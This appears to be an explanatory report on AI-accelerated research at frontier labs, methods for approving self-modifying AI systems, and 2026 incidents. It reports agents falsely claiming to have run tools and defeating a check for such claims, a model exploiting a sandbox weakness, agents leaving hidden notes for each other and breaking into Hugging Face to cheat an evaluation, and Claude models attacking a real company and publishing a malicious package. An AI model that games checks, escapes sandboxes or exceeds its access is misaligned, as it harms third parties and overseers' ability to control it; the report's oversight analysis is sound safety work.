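
### What researchers report about themselves

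The highest estimates come from asking staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express, staff using the company's best internal model in October put their gain at around 12 times on average in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

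METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size and for the wording and coarseness of its questions. METR's own past research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

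Outsiders' estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before the announcement of Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later.

The staff could be roughly right about their own tasks even if the company as a whole is nowhere near 12 times faster. By Amdahl's law, if work that used to take up about 55% of the time became 12 times faster, the company's overall speed would double. That share is plausible, but the calculation doesn't show that the 12-fold figure is accurate.

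Self-reports will probably get less reliable. People can estimate how long a job would take without AI only if they remember doing such jobs without it, and one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. A randomised trial, in which some researchers have to do a task without AI, would not rely on these estimates. But the people working without AI would be out of practice, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

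### Measuring the speed of the whole laboratory

The alternative is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of how the work gets done. Anthropic tracks this with AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The acceleration is $b_1/b_0$, where $b_0$ is the average yearly rise in the index before a chosen date and $b_1$ is the average yearly rise after it. METR's figure of 1.9 is such a ratio, with October 2025 as the dividing date.

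METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside measurement so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

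The result depends on which models go into the calculation:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, with Anthropic's newest unreleased models added | 1.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR, range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The step from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that progress was otherwise unchanged. An overseer without access to unreleased models could therefore miss the acceleration for months.

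The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR could not determine which is right.

The index has its own weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than elsewhere. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the normal rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

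### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. People could have invented the training method behind reasoning models without help from AI, but its effect on a graph of scores would look much like AI speeding up its own development.

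METR therefore had to look for other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

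An acceleration of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so this figure includes only the additional help since then.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a regulator could see them without publishing them.

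People disagree about what the evidence means. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations inflated the estimate. I think Anthropic's models are very probably improving faster and AI is probably the main reason, but any estimate of the size of its contribution is an informed guess.

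### When the speed-up feeds itself

A laboratory that has become twice as fast may simply stay twice as fast. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder. A simple growth model makes the condition exact:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\phi-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI capability, and the left side is its growth rate. Doubling $A$ makes research $2^{\phi}$ times faster, but the next doubling also takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much work. The constant $c$ stands for staff and computing, which the model holds fixed. Growth accelerates if $\phi>\beta$, stays steady if $\phi=\beta$, and slows down if $\phi<\beta$.

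Suppose that each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, and that the latest took 12 months. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times faster, the next two take 16 and 21 months. If each makes research 2.5 times faster, they take 9.6 and 7.7 months.

Amdahl's law makes the condition harder to meet. As AI gets faster at the tasks it already does, the total speed-up approaches its ceiling of $1/(1-a)$, and $\phi$ falls towards zero. $\phi$ stays high only if AI keeps taking over more of the work or the laboratory spends less time waiting. An overseer should worry more about AI taking on new kinds of task than about it getting faster at old ones.

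Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's November report doesn't refute this, because a single shift from a slower rate to a faster one could occur whether or not the acceleration is self-sustaining. A rate that kept rising after researchers accounted for added staff and computing would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

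CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Lab leaders sounded more certain in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues). Pachocki expected OpenAI's current pace of work to lead to recursive self-improvement. But a month before Amodei's statement, Anthropic had reported that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

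Much of this apparent conflict comes from differing definitions of recursive self-improvement. Some companies count any use of AI to improve AI, while others require AI to do it autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Laboratories have used AI to improve AI for years, so by the looser definition Amodei was clearly right, and he arguably could have said so earlier. Neither his statement nor Pachocki's establishes that $\phi$ is greater than $\beta$.

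Forecasts that extrapolate Anthropic's index should be read with similar care. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended it to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and nearing full automation by the end of that year. That may happen, but the rapid rise behind his forecast covers only about six months, and the tasks still left for people are likely to be the hardest to automate.

### The companies' thresholds

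Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop the work, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

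It is hard to say whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

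METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the models appeared to have crossed it already.

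The answer may depend on whether all causes count or only AI. METR's central estimate is 1.9 for all causes and about 1.7 for AI's part. Both are below two, but both uncertainty ranges include it. A company that waits until the whole range is above two will act late, while one that acts as soon as the range includes two will sometimes act unnecessarily. For a safeguard like better security, acting too early seems less harmful than acting too late. In November, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

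The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Reaching this level requires stronger security. A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

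The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. The first is met when the use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the second when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Both call for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and the second calls for more than the first. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so two careful overseers could look at the same data and disagree about whether the first threshold has been met.

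No everyday measure can show whether a company has crossed one of these thresholds. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a level of its published automation metrics at which it would limit its work. An overseer at OpenAI could see agent-workdays rise from 3 to 30 per human workday without knowing whether research had become five times faster.

Overseers can use Amdahl's law to get some warning of a fivefold speed-up. Research can't become five times faster until AI has sped up at least 80% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. If AI does its part ten times faster, the share has to be about 89%. Monthly estimates of that share would show overseers how close the laboratory could be to a fivefold speed-up. Waiting to measure the speed-up itself would take much longer, and three months at five times the 2024 pace would already amount to 15 months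 of progress.

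## Approving changes that a system makes to itself

As AI agents do more of a laboratory's research, someone has to decide more often whether to approve the changes they propose. In the four-stage loop, this decision comes between evaluation and implementation. An overseer could ask for a proof that the change helps, a better test score, evidence that nothing else has got worse, or a person who can explain it.

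Chen and colleagues rank the checks that researchers use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has worked better where the checks were stronger. But the ranking only concerns how reliably a check applies a standard, and even a proof can't establish that the standard is the right one.

### Proof: the Gödel machine

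In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It runs an ordinary program for its tasks alongside another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as true. These describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility, which is the total reward it can expect from now on:

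$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present, and $T$ is the time when the machine stops running. Approval then works like this:

1. The proof searcher generates a candidate rewrite and derives theorems about it from the axioms.
2. It looks for a proof that $u(\text{switch now})>u(\text{keep the current program})$.
3. If it finds one, the machine installs the rewrite. Otherwise the machine carries on with its tasks and the search continues.

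Keeping the current program includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. A proof therefore has to show both that the rewrite is an improvement and that waiting for a better one isn't worth it. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can also replace its method of finding improvements, the update function $\mathcal{U}$ in Pu and colleagues' notation.

Nobody has made this kind of proof practical for a modern AI system. One obstacle is the number of possible proofs to search. If each step could go ten ways, there are $10^{30}$ possible proofs of 30 steps, and a useful proof about a large program would be far longer. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to write axioms that connect a language model's billions of weights to its reward, which depends on what people ask it to do. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic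 leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine could miss rewrites that would help. Missing them is safer than installing bad ones, but the machine can't improve unless it finds a proof.

Proof is more useful for small pieces of software. Suppose an agent replaces a sorting routine with a faster one. It could prove that both routines return the same list for every input, and a short, separate program could check the proof. A laboratory might reasonably demand such a proof for changes to the code that limits what an agent can do.

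A correct proof does not show that its premises are right. Suppose the utility counts finished coding tasks but not security breaches. A rewrite that removes a slow security scan could then be provably better, though the laboratory would not want it. A mistake in the axioms about the hardware could also lead to a valid proof of a false conclusion. People would still have to approve the utility and the axioms without a proof to rely on.

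### Measured performance: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system evolves coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds but leave the underlying model's weights unchanged.

A run starts with an archive that holds one simple agent. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive. A language model reads the parent's failed attempts at benchmark tasks and suggests a change, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The software then tests the copy on coding tasks. If the copy still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

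Joining the archive is therefore easy, and the score matters mainly for choosing the next parent. A version's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. A version that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the software is more likely to try it next. Keeping weaker versions was worthwhile, because some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

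Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real faults in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The method depends on coding scores fairly measuring skill at self-modification. This is plausible because editing one's own code is a coding task. A translation score would be a much less plausible measure.

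The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, confined the changes to the agents' own code, recorded every version's ancestry, and supervised the process. These safeguards limit the harm a bad version can do and help people trace where it came from, but they don't make the score more accurate.

In a separate experiment, some agents claimed to have run software tools that they had not run, so the researchers used the system to breed agents without this fault. They scored each version with a check for false claims. One version got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem, which the researchers discovered by inspecting what it had changed. Without that inspection, the software would have treated it as the best version and a strong candidate for the next parent.

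A laboratory can reduce this risk by putting the check where the agent can't edit it, and by testing promising versions with a second check that wasn't used to select them. Pu and colleagues cite research in which acceptance scores rose while externally measured correctness declined.

Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which an agent can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own improvement procedure. Researchers contaminated some of the benchmark tasks, and the agents learned an insecure coding habit from them. Later versions inherited the habit and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Repairing a faulty benchmark is therefore not enough, and the laboratory may have to go back to a version of the system from before the fault. It can do that only if it has kept such a version and knows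 when the fault began.

### A limit on drift: SAHOO

A system can improve on its benchmark and get worse at something the benchmark doesn't cover. One response is to measure how far it has moved from its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combined four kinds of change into a Goal Drift Index:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

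Each $\Delta$ measures how much the system's current answers differ from the original model's, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Always using the original for comparison is a good choice because small changes in one direction then add up in $\Delta$. If the software compared each version only with the one before, every change could look harmless.

To compare meanings, the software turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then calculates

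$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}}=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. The vocabulary measure compares how often each word appears. The structural measure looks at features such as length, lists and blocks of code, and the distribution measure compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread.

Experts labelled a sample of answers as drifted or not, and the researchers chose four weights and a threshold of 0.44 that matched the labels well. The sample covered 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations, which is not much data for setting five parameters.

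Under this formula, replacing an answer with an unrelated one adds only about 0.19 to the index through the change in meaning, because two unrelated texts have a cosine near 0. Adding the word "not" can reverse an answer while barely changing its vocabulary or structure, and it probably doesn't move the embedding far. If the original answer was wrong, correcting it counts as drift. An overseer can use the index to detect that a system has changed, but a person still has to judge whether the change is bad.

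SAHOO stops the process as soon as one of these things happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains passes a threshold;
- an answer satisfies none of its constraints, such as being valid code or not making up facts;
- the drift index passes its threshold;
- the system reaches the maximum number of cycles, which was 20 in the main experiments.

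The risk of losing earlier gains comes from the trend in quality so far:

$$R\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_{\max}-\delta-\hat Q_{\text{next}}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the best quality so far, $\delta$ is the smallest loss that matters, $\hat Q_{\text{next}}$ is the forecast for the next cycle, $\sigma$ is the usual variation, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Suppose the best score is 0.80 and both $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are 0.02. A forecast of 0.79 gives a risk of 31%, and the process continues. A forecast of 0.75 gives 93%, which is above the main threshold of 80.3%, and the process stops.

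The rule about constraints is weaker than it sounds, because it stops the process only when an answer satisfies none of them. The score is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies, so an answer that breaks three out of four would not stop the process.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the framework on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Mean drift | Broken constraints |
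|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the broken constraints involved made-up facts. Truthfulness also improved least, perhaps because more fluent writing makes false statements more convincing. Software can exactly check the constraints on code and mathematics, so their perfect records are weak evidence of how SAHOO would handle vaguer goals.

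These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. Each cycle gave the model a new prompt based on the faults in its last answer, and Sahoo and colleagues describe no retraining. The experiment therefore tested repeated revision of answers, the mildest kind of self-improvement. The researchers argue that a system without safeguards would have drifted much further, but they did not run one, so drift might have stayed low without them. They also give two figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%, but their count of 173 out of 189 matches only the higher one.

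Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles, but this advice needs adapting before a laboratory uses it. In their own tests, quality typically settled after eight or nine cycles, and the tasks that went wrong crossed a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, so many reviews would come after the process had ended. If each cycle were a training run, the gap between reviews would be far too long. A-Evolve-Training, with its four rounds, would have finished before its first review. A laboratory would do better to schedule reviews by how much a change could affect than by counting cycles. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend saving a checkpoint at every cycle and giving people a way to halt the process from outside, and both are good advice however fast the cycles run.

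### A fixed gate: ReSI

A laboratory can specify which losses it will accept instead of limiting change in general. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrains a model to refuse harmful requests. In each round, the software finds requests that the model wrongly answers, an AI research agent tries different ways of retraining it, and a fixed gate determines which of the retrained models are eligible to replace it. The eligible model with the largest safety gain is used in the next round. If none is eligible, the process stops and keeps the current model.

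A candidate $M'$ passes the gate only if all three conditions hold:

$$g>0,\qquad BC(M')\ge BC(M_0)-0.03,\qquad IF(M')\ge IF(M_0)-0.03.$$

The gain $g$ is the fall in the share of harmful requests that succeed, compared with the current model. $BC$ is the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers, and $IF$ is the share of instructions it follows. $M_0$ is the model before the first round. If the gate compared each candidate with its immediate predecessor instead of $M_0$, a model could lose 3 points in every round and be 9 points worse after three rounds.

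The gate rejected candidates, including a retrained version of Qwen that had become safer but whose score for following instructions had fallen from 98% to 92%. ReSI trained it further until the score reached 96%, and then accepted the result. For each of the four models in the study, the system accepted one to three rounds before no new candidate passed. The average success rate of a type of attack not used in training fell from 86% to 31%.

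But a gate protects only the abilities it tests. Ministral, another of the models, passed even though its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. It also lost 3.3 points on a broader test of knowledge. Neither test was part of the gate. Adding them would protect those abilities, but any that remained untested would still be unprotected.

The sample sizes are a weakness too. ReSI used 50 harmless requests to check that the model had not become too quick to refuse. A model that answers 48 of them scores 96%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, almost as large as the 3-point loss that the gate allows, so chance could easily decide whether a candidate passes. The standard safety panel had 128 requests, and any gain was enough, so one fewer successful attack could satisfy that condition. Choosing the candidate with the largest gain also favours those that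 scored well on the panel by chance. Some of the validation questions also appeared in the final tests, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that those results are not independent evidence and that single runs don't establish statistical significance.

The final percentages also depend on what someone decided to count as a successful attack. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance with the harmful request, counted. A response that scored 4 contained clearly prohibited material, but the attack was still recorded as unsuccessful. An overseer who reads only the percentages would not know that the threshold was set this high.

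ReSI keeps the gate and the search procedure fixed while the model changes, so it is a bounded system in Chen and colleagues' sense. Zheng and colleagues suggest that later versions could also revise the rules for improving a training recipe. If those rules change, an overseer should test the procedure again, because Pu and colleagues warn that changing the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier checks. A gate that works for cautious retraining may fail once the system has learned to train hard on whatever the gate measures.

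### Human understanding: comprehension audits

A person can approve a change that has passed every test without knowing what the change does. Bodkin and colleagues propose making that knowledge a condition of going ahead. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners do in a thesis defense.

An audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may contain hundreds of edits or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, including the parts that AI did. Several people can divide the questions, as long as somebody understands each important part.

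The auditors choose contributions for their importance, because records suggest that nobody read them carefully, or at random. They study the code and results before telling the team which contributions they chose. They then meet the team at short notice, to leave little time for cramming, and the meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but not to answer the auditors' questions. They must say if they learned something only after approving the change.

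To meet the standard, the team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was done, and be familiar with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that well. This makes the standard achievable, but a team can meet it without understanding the model it has produced.

A team fails if it has a critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area. The laboratory must then pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release work, and the laboratory could have to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal, and the laboratory may not punish individuals. A team with lesser gaps passes conditionally, with a deadline for fixing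 them.

Two fictional cases in the proposal show what separates a pass from a fail. In one, a team has built software that tests many training configurations and automatically promotes the best checkpoint. The lead explains the design well. When the auditors ask about runs that end early, he says the software leaves them out. That answer sounds fine, but the auditors ask one more question and find that the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be promoted. Nobody present knows whether that has happened, and the team fails. The fault resembles the one in the time-zone example, where crashing solutions got full marks.

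In the other case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, repeats the test, gets a normal result and reports only that one. She can't justify leaving out the first result, but she knows what she did and what remains unexplained, so her team passes. Bodkin and colleagues defend this by arguing that teams should not have a reason to hide their mistakes. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee sound science, and a laboratory would need other checks on the result itself.

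Auditors can't examine everything. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ random audits is

$$P=1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f=25\%$, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With $f=5\%$, the same chance requires 90 audits. But if a laboratory produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody understands 250 of them, 17 audits would find about four of the 250 and leave the rest in place. Audits can reveal that approval has become careless, but they can't replace the approval of each change.

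No laboratory has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is a small amount for a large laboratory. The pilot might still be inconclusive, since staff could pass every audit either because they understand their work or because the questions are too easy.

### Does oversight become empty?

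The case for audits rests partly on a claim by Lin and colleagues (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues cite. Lin and colleagues propose that once human understanding falls below a critical level, people still sign off on changes but their approval no longer prevents anything.

The volume of work makes this a realistic concern. If careful review of an Anthropic engineer's code took 45 minutes a day in 2024, the eightfold rise in merged code would increase that to six hours. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore", according to Bodkin and colleagues.

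The proposal's best numbers come from a study of 2,135 open-source repositories (shared stores of code) from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, the share fell below 30%.

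But reviewers left far fewer comments per line. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. If these rates applied to the regular contributors, their reviewers would be leaving about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. It therefore seems more likely that reviewers had too much code to review than that they were making less effort.

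Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Cleaner code needs fewer of them, some of the extra lines are in files that no one would normally read, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. Public projects also work differently from laboratories. The data show that review has become thinner, but not that it has fallen below a critical level, because nobody has measured that level.

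Working with AI may also erode the understanding that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. These developers were new to the library, so experts checking familiar code may fare better.

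A manager who can't read code can still refuse a change that fails an independent test, and can return to an earlier checkpoint, so the claim that oversight becomes empty is too strong if taken literally. ReSI's gate stopped bad candidates without anyone understanding their weights. But somebody must understand the gate, because if the scoring program is wrong and nobody knows how it works, a manager's approval adds nothing.

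It is therefore more important to understand some parts of the system than others. A laboratory might make 5,000 changes a month and judge them with 20 scoring programs. People could not understand every change, but they could understand all 20 programs, and a fault in one program could affect hundreds of decisions. Audits would be most useful if they covered the scoring programs first and then a sample of the changes.

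### Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap

The obvious way to handle the volume of changes is to let AI review the work of AI. Anthropic has already automated part of alignment research. Zheng and colleagues report that its automated alignment researchers have developed training methods that reduce known faults in models, one fault at a time. This is encouraging because it suggests that AI can help with safety as well as capability.

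Anthropic's August 2026 post is weaker support for letting AI approve changes. Its title specifies "well-characterized" failures, meaning faults people can already describe and measure. A system that can measure a fault can try many remedies and keep what works, but approval also has to catch faults nobody has described yet.

In ReSI, the same model, GPT-4o, recommended how to retrain the candidates and judged how harmful their responses were. Separate software enforced the gate, so the model could not approve a candidate directly. But if GPT-4o failed to recognise some kind of harm, it would neither recommend training to fix that harm nor penalise the candidate for it. Using a different model as the judge would help, as would having people check a sample of its verdicts.

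Bodkin and colleagues consider AI review a useful control, but they don't accept it as a replacement for human understanding until someone has made a strong safety case for it. They note that AI-written criticism can still help human reviewers. An AI reviewer could read 5,000 changes, explain the 50 that look riskiest and point to the exact lines that seem risky. People would then check those lines and a random sample of the other 4,950 changes.

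Others are prepared to go further, and Bodkin and colleagues point to a research programme by Lu and colleagues and a startup called Recursive, which both aim to automate AI research fully. Both acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem. A laboratory could settle part of the dispute by planting faults in its agents' work and comparing how many are found by people alone, by AI reviewers alone, and by both together. The results would apply only to the kinds of fault planted, but they would be a better basis for deciding how much to delegate than the number of changes waiting for approval.

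## When something goes wrong: incidents, pauses and restarts

Monitors and approval rules help only if somebody acts when a run goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models repeatedly reached websites or computers that should have been off limits. Only one of the five main cases definitely happened in a training run. The others happened in tests, in internal use, or in tasks whose purpose outsiders have not been able to determine.

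### The main incidents of 2026

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 20 July, was about a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company was using internally on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's public instructions told entrants to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated computer, should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour.

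OpenAI caught this and other unwanted behaviour because it was monitoring the model's use, though it did not publish how long each discovery took. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session rather than one action at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

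The attack on Hugging Face happened during tests of hacking ability, but the trouble began in training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in May, in an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. By 26 May some had used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed at about that time, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how much the notes mattered. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the service broke down under the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

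Agents were back on the internet the next day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to their test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. Investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face a day later.

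The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but many carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. During a run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and the scoring reinforced them. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, extended its monitoring and begun rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

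OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a setup mistake left them connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that there was no connection. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

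In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, which it had found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

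Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's changes. A classifier now blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution. They should tell Claude not to use the internet rather than tell it that there is no internet access, because a false statement about the setup can lead Claude to mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

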